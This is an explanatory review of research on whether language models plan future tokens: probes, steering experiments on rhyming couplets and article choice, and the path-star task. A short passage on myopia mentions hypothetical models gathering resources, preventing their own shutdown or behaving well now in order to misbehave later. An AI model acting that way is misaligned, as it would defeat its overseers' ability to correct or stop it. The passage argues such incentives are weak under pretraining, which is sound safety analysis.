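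The matrix $A$ compresses the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result back to the hidden state's original size. The vector $e_\delta$ specifies how many tokens ahead to predict. The language model's final step converts $\tilde h$ into token probabilities. The researchers trained separate probes to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. The length probe has a slightly different output.

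They tested Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter model on 12 tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to general knowledge. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks with reinforcement learning, and expected its shorter, more regular reasoning to give an upper bound on planning.

In the Parity task, models must decide whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They reason by going through the sequence and counting. The table gives the probability that the probe assigned to the final answer, where guessing would give 0.5.

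| Point in the reasoning | Seven-billion-weight model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Best point after the count | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The whole sequence is in the prompt, so in principle the hidden states could have contained the answer much earlier, but the probe could not predict it until the count was complete. However, the models did little better than chance when they had to answer without written reasoning. A hidden state cannot contain an answer that the model has not been able to compute, so the result reflects how much a model can compute without writing intermediate steps.

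On general knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues consider this a rough first impression rather than a plan, because these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. That comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, which reads one hidden state, while a model answering directly can use all its layers and attend to the whole question. The researchers also used the early signal to decide which questions needed no reasoning. Qwen3-32B then skipped reasoning on 16.2 percent of questions in one common-sense test and on none of the Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy over all the tasks.

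Individual tokens also became harder to predict with distance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's top five predictions included the true token more than half the time for each of the next two tokens. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except in tasks such as Parity, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

The length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. Parity was an exception, but there the length is roughly proportional to the length of the sequence in the prompt. These results seem to conflict with those of Dong and colleagues on response length, and with Merzouk (2026). *LLMs Linearly Encode Their Remaining Output Length* (Merzouk, 2026) reports that linear probes can predict the total length of a response from the last hidden state of the prompt in three models with seven or eight billion weights.

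The difference may come from the texts each study used. Dong and colleagues used varied requests and left out responses of more than 1,000 tokens, so the type of request could explain much of the variation in length. Xu and colleagues looked at one task at a time, and Qwen3-32B's reasoning averaged more than 7,000 tokens. It is much easier to predict that an essay will be longer than an answer giving a date than to predict which of two similar problems will take more reasoning.

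### Why a readable future is not a plan

A probe can predict later tokens in a predictable text whether or not the model has planned them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The model only has to add 2 at each step, but a probe can learn to predict the number three places later because it is always 6 more than the current one. Ordinary text has similar but looser patterns. In Gemma 2, the features that mainly affected the next token were also the most useful for predicting later tokens.

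Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which are equal in every text the researchers collect, and the model uses only $a$ to choose a later word. A probe that reads $b$ will predict the word perfectly, but changing $b$ alone will change the probe's prediction without changing the model's word. More testing on ordinary text would not reveal this, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal there.

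Dong and colleagues found such a gap between what a probe can read and what a model can report. They asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses and to name the animal they would put in a story. The base models did about as badly as random guessing or worse, the chat models did only slightly better, and both did far worse than the probes. The models may still use this information when they write.

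### What a causal test must add

To show that a model uses a representation of a later word, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the later word changes to match. If a hidden state seems to represent "fox" and they replace that representation with one of "bear", the model should go on to write about a bear. If the story becomes incoherent instead, they have shown only that the change damaged something. Random changes of similar size help to rule out damage as the explanation for a result.

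Researchers also have to check how the effect reaches the later word. A change at the end of the prompt may alter the first word of the response, and the rest of the response may then differ only because it follows from that word. Researchers can test this by keeping the words in between the same and seeing whether the later word still changes. For planning, Hanna and Ameisen also require the representation to shape the words leading up to the planned one.

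The transplants in *Future Lens* are interventions, but they show only that GPT-J can extract later tokens from a hidden state when it has a prompt trained for the purpose. They leave open whether it relies on the same information when it continues the original text.

Hanna and Ameisen applied a causal test to the animal task of Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. Their probes predicted Llama-3-8B's animal about as well as in the original study, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at almost every layer. Probes on two of the Qwen3 models came close to 0.6, and those on the others scored below 0.5.

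The researchers then paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced all the hidden states at the last position of one prompt with those from the other. If the information found by the probe determined the animal, the model should write the animal from the other prompt. Hanna and Ameisen cite this experiment as evidence that a successful probe doesn't prove planning. But the experiment tests only one position. The model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so it could have taken the animal from a representation stored at another position.

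In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the program found a single best line, they predicted the best move two turns ahead from its hidden states with 92 percent accuracy. They also found that the hidden states at the squares of future moves had an unusually large causal effect on the move the program chose.

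## Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models

Rhyming couplets suit a causal test of planning because the first line fixes the sound that must end the second, but a model must write several other words first. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic changed the representation of a rhyme word inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, and the model wrote a different line that led up to a different word. Tests on open models have since given mixed results.

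In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words leading up to the later word so that it fits. A model that improvises instead writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line.

A model can plan forward without planning backward. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the representation has probably not affected that choice.

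### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder to look for plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A transcoder is a separate network trained to predict the output of a model's feedforward steps from the same input, using only a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

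An attribution graph traces one output of the model back through these features. To build it, the researchers replace the feedforward steps with the transcoder, add a correction for the transcoder's errors on that prompt, and hold the attention weights fixed. They then calculate how much each feature adds to every later feature and to the output. They remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

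The graph describes this substitute, not Haiku itself, so it can only suggest how Haiku works. To test a suggestion, the researchers strengthen or suppress the features in Haiku and see what it writes.

### The "grab it" couplet

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step.

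Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph led from "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates at the line break then supported the choice of "rabbit" at the end of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line.

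The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. They tried the change at one position after another, and it affected the last word only when made at the line break, the only place where the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active.

To test for backward planning, the researchers built a second graph for the word "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break supported features that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". The planned word had therefore influenced the words leading up to it.

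In a broader test, the researchers added either the "rabbit" or the "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 percent of cases.

| Added feature | Haiku's second line |
|---|---|
| None | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| "Green" | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
| "Rabbit" | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. |

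Neither new ending rhymes with "light", so the added feature overrode the rhyme. The lines still make sense, which would be unlikely if adding the feature had only damaged the model. In another poem, the "rabbit" feature led to a line ending in "a timid hare", so such a feature may represent a meaning without determining the exact word.

### How often Haiku planned

The 70 percent figure measures how often adding a feature redirects a line, not how often Haiku plans without this intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some, or that Haiku does not always plan.

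The method has other limits. Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Because the method treats attention weights as fixed, a graph also cannot show why a later position attended to the line break.

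A second group at Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, with a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, rebuilt the hidden state from both versions, and took the difference $\Delta$ between them. They then steered the model, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to see how the output changes:

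$$h\rightarrow h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

$h$ is the hidden state at the line break, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Opus wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions can contain invented details, so the steering is better evidence than the descriptions themselves.

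The test used only this one couplet, which Anthropic had published in full in March 2025. Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training, and a model that has memorized a line could represent its last word early without working out a rhyme.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

A simpler test of planning requires a model to look only one word ahead. English uses "an" before a vowel sound, so a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to anticipate "accountant" to choose the right article. Hanna and Ameisen had Claude 4 Sonnet write such descriptions of professions and objects, then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. Of the final 458 descriptions, 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

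Every model was usually right when the answer was "a", but this proves little because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models never chose "an". The models with four and eight billion weights chose it in some cases that required it, and only the 14-billion-weight model chose it in more than 80 percent of them.

Even the smallest models often named the expected noun when the researchers supplied the correct article, so ignorance of the nouns does not explain the failures. Small models failed in the same way with "is" and "are". After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they wrote "are 1 dog", so they could subtract but did not use the result in time to choose the verb. Models with eight billion weights or more were always right on this task.

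Hanna and Ameisen then used attribution graphs to find features for the expected noun at the word "is", just before the article. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion weights. Multiplying random features did not help. Those two models had far fewer active features for the noun when they failed than when they succeeded.

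The vector for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" without any planning, because it resembles the vector for "an". To test this, the researchers held all other features fixed, so that the noun features could act only directly on the output. The effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through other features, including some that promote a particular article.

Performance on the task does not generalize easily. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", no model chose "la" in more than about 60 percent of the cases that required it, and Hanna and Ameisen found few features for the expected noun. They conclude that the models have separate mechanisms for separate tasks and no general ability to plan.

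### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) wanted a method that needed few enough resources to use on many models, so they didn't use transcoders. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, including both base and chat versions. They used another language model to write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ain". For each family, they used 85 lines to calculate steering vectors and 20 for testing.

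To steer from one rhyme family to another, they subtracted the average hidden states of the two:

$$s_{1\to2}=1.5\,\big(\bar h_2-\bar h_1\big)$$

Here $\bar h_1$ is the average hidden state, at a chosen layer and position, over first lines from the original family, and $\bar h_2$ is the same average for the new family. They added this vector at one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line.

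Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the steered second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered line ended in the correct one. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

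Maar and colleagues used a regeneration test for backward planning. They removed the last word of a finished second line and asked the model to supply it again without the first line. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit the rhyme, those words alone should tend to lead it back to the same rhyme. For example, "bathed in a golden" makes "light" a likely next word even when there is no first line to rhyme with. Every model produced words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models produced words from the new family at a similar rate.

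Maar and colleagues also applied their method to questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark changed both the noun and how often the model used "a" or "an". They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with one billion or more parameters.

A possible weakness of the regeneration test is that lines could pass it more often than chance without backward planning. A model might write a line without planning a rhyme, happen to reach "in the middle of the night", and end the line there because "night" rhymes. The words before "night" would then predict it well even though the model had not chosen them to lead to it.

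### Couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen3 models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time and at least a matching vowel about 80 percent of the time.

The attribution graphs mostly showed the models choosing the rhyming word late. The larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to attend to the end of the first line. This brought the rhyme sound into the second line, where it helped select the last word. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the line, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon.

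To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and added those for a new sound. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, more than they did when the researchers merely sampled a second line at random.

Backward planning requires those words to suit the new rhyme, not just to change. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one written under steering, and continued to steer the model towards the new rhyme. If the steered version had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have found it more easily from there, but it did about equally well from both. When they stopped steering, the model still completed the steered version with the original rhyme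 about 60 percent of the time. The larger models showed a slight trend towards backward planning, but the evidence was weak.

In a few couplets, the models did activate features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while the models continued simple children's stories. Larger models more often adapted the nearby words to fit the target word, writing, for example, "had a recurring dream" when steered towards "dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the nearby words. This planning covered a short phrase, far less than the whole line that Haiku appeared to plan.

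### The rhyme word or the line break

If a model stores a plan at the line break, changing the hidden state there should change the rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well, and much better than probes at the first words of the second line.

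To test whether the models used this information, they took pairs of similar first lines with different endings, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". While the model processed the first version, they replaced its hidden state at one position with the one from the second version and counted how often the completion rhymed with "fear". One successful completion ended "someone would appear".

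The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when the researchers replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Changed at the rhyme word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself. In some of them, probes could also read the rhyme at the line break, even though the models hardly used that information.

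Changing one layer at a time showed where the transfer happens in Gemma 3 27B. In the early layers, changing the rhyme word redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, this effect fell sharply, while the effect of changing the line break rose and reached 63 percent at layer 33. After that, the rhyme evidently depends mainly on the line break.

Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. These heads attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Replacing only the information they carry between these two positions redirected the rhyme in 57 percent of completions, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

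These figures come from only five pairs of first lines, with 20 completions each. The 63 percent rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 78 percent, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The difference from the other models is still too large to be due to chance. Steering vectors calculated from 1,000 prompts gave the same difference, and Maar and colleagues had independently found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B.

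### Small models that improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the "grab it" couplet to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that both promote a later word and change the text leading up to it. Suppressing such a feature had to change the next token and at least one token after that, and remove the later word from the output. No group of features met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word, so Nainani and colleagues classify the rhyme as improvised.

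They did find planning in the same model on some short programming problems. In one, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. While predicting a comma, the model already had an active feature for that "1". When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvisation across similar problems, and even from one token to the next.

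Their test can be too strict, because it misses a plan that affects only later words in a line and not the next word. It can also be too lenient. In another problem, suppressing a feature for "sort" led the model to begin a different program that didn't need "sort". Almost any change that led the model to begin that program would have made the word disappear.

Another replication attempt shows how easily a test can identify the wrong position. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) used transcoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, the prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word, which should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words ending in "-out" and added a feature for "around" at one position at a time. The probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, but only when the feature was added at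 the final position of the prompt.

The paper's original version, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of the Haiku result. A correction in July withdrew part of that claim. The intervention worked right before the rhyme word, while in Haiku it worked at the line break, several words earlier. An intervention just before the rhyme word could also change the output of a model that improvises its rhymes.

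*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a follow-up, tested seven combinations of small models and transcoders. Random features also had their greatest effect at the final position, though a much smaller one, so a peak there is partly a general property of such interventions. When Jacopin instead added a rhyme word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, that word was the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

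Jacopin selected features by the words they directly promote, so the search could have missed a plan stored in some other form. In a further test that didn't use the transcoder, Jacopin replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin calls the findings "a boundary condition rather than a refutation" of the Haiku result, since they concern models with at most 2.6 billion weights.

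### Why the studies disagree

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them.

| Study | Models | Where a change redirected the rhyme | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Forward and backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Rhyme word in all; line break mainly in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Planning is universal |
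| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line, in larger models | Forward planning, little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, 0.6B to 70B | Rhyme word in most; line break only in Gemma 3 27B | One model has a plan at the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Just before the last word | Improvised couplet, some planning in code |

Much of the disagreement comes from steering at different token positions. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so changing its hidden state is similar to changing the word in the prompt. A model that attends to that word only when it has to produce a rhyme would respond in the same way as a model that had planned. Successful steering there shows that the model uses the word's sound, but it doesn't show when the model selects an ending. An effect at the line break is better evidence of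 planning, because the line break has no sound of its own and the model must have put the information there.

The studies also look for different kinds of plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, such as "rabbit". Maar and colleagues steered models towards a family of rhymes, and they count a representation of any property of the later word as a plan. A model can represent the ending "-ight" without representing a specific word such as "night" or "light", which gives it less basis for adjusting the words in between.

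The two tests for backward planning measure different things. Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line suggests its rhyme more often than chance, and a short phrase at the end, such as "in the night", is enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether words written under steering suit the new rhyme better than the original words do. A model that adjusts only the last few words in some lines could pass the first test and show almost no effect on the second. Maar and colleagues also found that two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B carry the rhyme into the second line and mostly affect the output near its end, which fits this explanation.

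A similar difference explains the results on "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen measured whether a model chooses the right article unaided, while Maar and colleagues measured whether steering makes an article more common. A small model can respond to steering but still fail to choose the right article without it. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors may also have affected the article directly, since they came from questions whose answers differed in both the noun and the article. Hanna and Ameisen checked for such a direct effect in their experiment.

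The studies give good evidence of backward planning for "an" in a 14-billion-weight model and for some whole lines in Haiku. For most open models, they show that the first line's rhyme affects the second line, but not that the model chooses the second line's ending before it starts writing that line. Size alone does not explain which models store the rhyme at the line break, because Gemma 3 27B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not.

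### What a planned rhyme shows about training

A plan for a later word can look like proof that training rewarded the model for preparing ahead. But anticipating a rhyme also helps a model to predict the very next word. Human poets choose the words of a line to suit its ending, so the ending carries information about every word before it. If $w$ stands for the last word of the line, the probability of the next token is

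$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=\sum_w p(w\mid\text{text})\;p(\text{next}\mid w,\text{text})$$

Suppose a line so far reads "His hunger was", and the rhyme gives it a 60 percent chance of ending in "rabbit" and a 40 percent chance of ending in "habit". Suppose also that "like" comes next with probability 0.5 in lines ending in "rabbit" and 0.1 in lines ending in "habit". The probability of "like" is then $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$. If a model that ignores the rhyme gives "like" a probability of 0.2, using the rhyme lowers the loss on that token from 1.61 to 1.08 nats. Even a loss that counted only the next token would therefore reward the model for considering in advance how the line might end.

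The choice between "a" and "an" is an even clearer case. The feature for "accountant" is active at "is", and the next token is the article that depends on it. The loss at that position can train the feature without any signal from later positions. Articles are also very common in text, while couplets are rare. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a small model may learn to plan for articles and not for couplets because articles matter more to its total loss. The base versions of most Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an" than the chat versions, so this ability does not depend on later training. (Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on its own outputs.)

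In general, training on the immediate loss can reinforce backward planning, because representing the planned word improves predictions of the words before it. Pre-caching, by contrast, is easiest to establish when a representation has no use until later, as with the sines in the artificial task of Wu and colleagues.

The position of Haiku's plan complicates the argument. Its "rabbit" features were active only at the line break, where the next token was "His". The word "like" came later, so the loss on predicting it could train the computation at the line break only through the cross-position gradient. That would be pre-caching, and it may well have contributed.

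But the features could have arisen without it. The ending of a line also affects its first word, so the loss at the line break gives some reward for anticipating the rhyme. In the moonlight poem, for example, the line ending in "green" opened with "Upon" instead of "Illuminating". The features could also have come from circuit sharing. The "green" feature that Lindsey and colleagues used is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, so the model may have learned it where it was immediately useful and then reused it at the line break.

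All these experiments on rhymes and articles examined finished models, so they cannot show how the features formed. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the cross-position gradient and check whether features for the rhyme word still appear at the line break. Without that comparison, these features are evidence that a model plans ahead, but not by themselves evidence of pre-caching.

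## Why next-token training does not reward steering the text

When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", it chose "like" partly because of a word that came later. But next-token training does not reward a model for steering the text, which means choosing a token for its effect on what follows. Training favours "like" only to the extent that human writers use it there, and a model gains nothing by choosing words that would make the rest of the poem easier to predict.

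### Three senses of myopia

In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus separates three meanings of "myopic". Only one of them applies to next-token training.

| Sense | Meaning | True of next-token training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | Not thinking about the future | No |
| Value myopia | Giving no weight to the accuracy of later predictions | No |
| Consequence-blindness | Ignoring the effects of one's own outputs | Yes, if the training text does not depend on those outputs |

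Thinking about the future can improve the next prediction, as with rhymes, so training is not cognitively myopic. A model predicts a strong chess player's next move better if it works out how the opponent could reply.

It is not value-myopic because the cross-position gradient trains earlier computation to help with later predictions. As an example, janus cites evidence that models recall facts about a noun as soon as it appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model starts to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". (Circuit sharing could also explain this, so the experiments with myopic training are better evidence.)

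Consequence-blindness matters most for safety. A model that ignored the effects of its outputs would have no reason to gather resources, prevent its own shutdown or behave well now in order to misbehave later, because these actions only serve later goals. Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind because people wrote the text before the model produced anything. This is only partly true when the training data includes text written by language models.

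### Why no gradient favours easier text

Pretraining minimizes the average loss over a fixed collection of texts. Changing the weights changes the probabilities the model gives to these texts, but not which texts it has to predict. Training also uses teacher forcing, so the model's own outputs never become its input.

Suppose that a certain passage continues with "however" 60 percent of the time and with "therefore" 40 percent of the time. What follows "however" is hard to predict and costs 5 nats in total, while what follows "therefore" costs only 1 nat. If the model gives "however" a probability of $q$, the expected loss is

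$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)+0.6\times5+0.4\times1$$

The last two terms add up to 3.4 nats, whatever the value of $q$. The rest of the loss is lowest at $q=0.6$, where it is 0.67 nats and the total is 4.07. Setting $q=0.1$ to avoid the hard text would raise the loss on this word to 1.42 nats and leave the later loss at 3.4, for a total of 4.82.

The cross-position gradient can reduce the 5 nats and the 1 nat by training the model to prepare better for each continuation, but it cannot change how often each continuation occurs. If the model has limited capacity, this preparation may make its estimate of 0.6 less accurate, but the loss does not reward shifting that estimate towards the easier word.

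The result would be different if the model's own choice determined which text came next, and if training took this into account. The expected loss would then be

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)+5q+1\times(1-q)$$

The total is lowest at $q\approx0.13$, where it is 2.80 nats. The model would now predict this word less accurately so that it could predict easy text more often.

### A model in three parts

In a comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld shows the same thing with a simple model. The data consist of triplets $(x,z_1,z_2)$. The model has to predict $z_1$ from $x$, and then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. One part, $f$, turns $x$ into an internal representation, and two further parts, $g_1$ and $g_2$, make the predictions. The two losses are

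$$\ell_1=\ell\big(z_1,\;g_1(f(x))\big)\qquad\qquad \ell_2=\ell\big(z_2,\;g_2(f(x),z_1)\big)$$

The loss $\ell_1$ trains $f$ and $g_1$, while $\ell_2$ trains $f$ and $g_2$. In a transformer, $f$ corresponds to hidden states that several positions use, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ correspond to the steps that turn those states into predictions.

Oesterheld's example uses the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. Given $x=10$, the model has to predict the tenth number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Suppose $g_2$ is too small to compute the eleventh number by itself. In principle, $g_1$ could output 55.0000000000034, which includes the ninth number, 34, in the last decimals. Then $g_2$ would only have to add 55 and 34.

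Training does not produce this trick. During training, $g_2$ receives the true value, 55, without the extra decimals, and $\ell_2$ does not train $g_1$. Even if $g_2$ received $g_1$'s output, training would remove the decimals because they make the first prediction slightly wrong.

Both losses train the shared part $f$, so it can learn to compute 34 and store it in the internal representation, where $g_2$ can use it. This is pre-caching, and it leaves the first prediction at 55.

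If $g_2$ received the output of $g_1$ during training, $f$ could also affect $\ell_2$ through that output. Training would then push $f$ to make $g_1$ produce outputs that help with $z_2$, unless the program stopped the gradient there. In a language model, the output is a sampled token, and ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through the sampling step. Feeding sampled tokens back into the input would therefore not reward steering unless training also had a way to credit each token for what followed.

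### A task where teacher forcing hides the plan

Teacher forcing can make planning unnecessary at most positions, because the model is given the true previous tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to show this. In this task, several paths of equal length lead out from one start node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them, for example 7–12–40–25–3.

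Only the first step requires a choice. A model can trace the path backwards from the goal without making any choices, since only one connection leads into each node, but it has to do this before it writes the first step.

Under teacher forcing, a model can predict most of the path without tracing anything. When it predicts the node after 12, the input already contains 12, so the model can look up the only connection leading out of that node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, the losses on the later nodes are close to zero, so they send almost no gradient back to earlier positions. The model has to learn the first step from the loss on that step alone. A method that gets one step of the backward search wrong does no better than a guess,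 so this loss gives little guidance.

The researchers trained several models on 200,000 graphs per task and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained, wrote the whole path correctly.

| Paths | Nodes per path | Random guess | Ordinary training | Path hidden from input | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
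| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, the model chose the first step no better than chance. To check that it was using the lookup, the researchers started it on a randomly chosen path. It followed that path to the end nearly every time, whether or not the path led to the goal.

To prevent the lookup, they replaced the path in the training input with identical placeholder tokens. This solved the task on most of the smaller graphs. With this change, a small model trained from scratch succeeded only on graphs with two paths of five nodes. Writing the path backwards solved all four tasks in the table, because every step is then a simple lookup.

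The researchers also trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone. It scored 18.9 percent on graphs with five paths, so the step is hard to learn even without easier tokens alongside it. The lookup hurts training by removing the help that the later nodes could have given with the first step.

Unlike consequence-blindness, this failure occurs even though the loss rewards planning, since the correct first step is also the true next token. With five paths, guessing gives a loss of $\ln5=1.61$ nats on that token. A model that traced the path could reduce this to zero, but gradient descent fails to find that solution.

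### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A writer may decide on the ending first and arrange the opening to suit it. A model that sees the true opening can predict much of the ending from it, and so may never learn how the ending shaped the opening. They did not test this, and acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text.

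Later work has found the failure to be fragile. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, first confirmed that small transformers fail even on graphs with nine nodes and an unlimited supply of new examples. Several small changes to the training then made the task learnable with teacher forcing:

- hiding or replacing some of the true nodes in the input
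- naming a node partway along the path as the target
- mixing paths of different lengths
- training on certain branching trees and testing on plain paths

Some of these changes leave the lookup available, so the lookup cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund argues that the changes work because they break the problem into smaller versions of itself. If the target is two steps from the start, the model can learn to trace two steps back before it has to trace four. However, all the methods became less reliable or failed as the graphs grew.

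The failure also depends on where the model gets the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used one large graph throughout training, so the model could memorize the connections in its weights. The prompt contained only the goal. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, models learned to predict the first step towards goals they had never been trained to reach, in some cases with 100 percent accuracy. This worked even when the only path-finding loss was on the first step.

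Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models had learned similar vectors for nodes on the same path. A model could therefore choose the first step by picking the neighbour of the start whose vector was most like the goal's, without tracing the path one node at a time.

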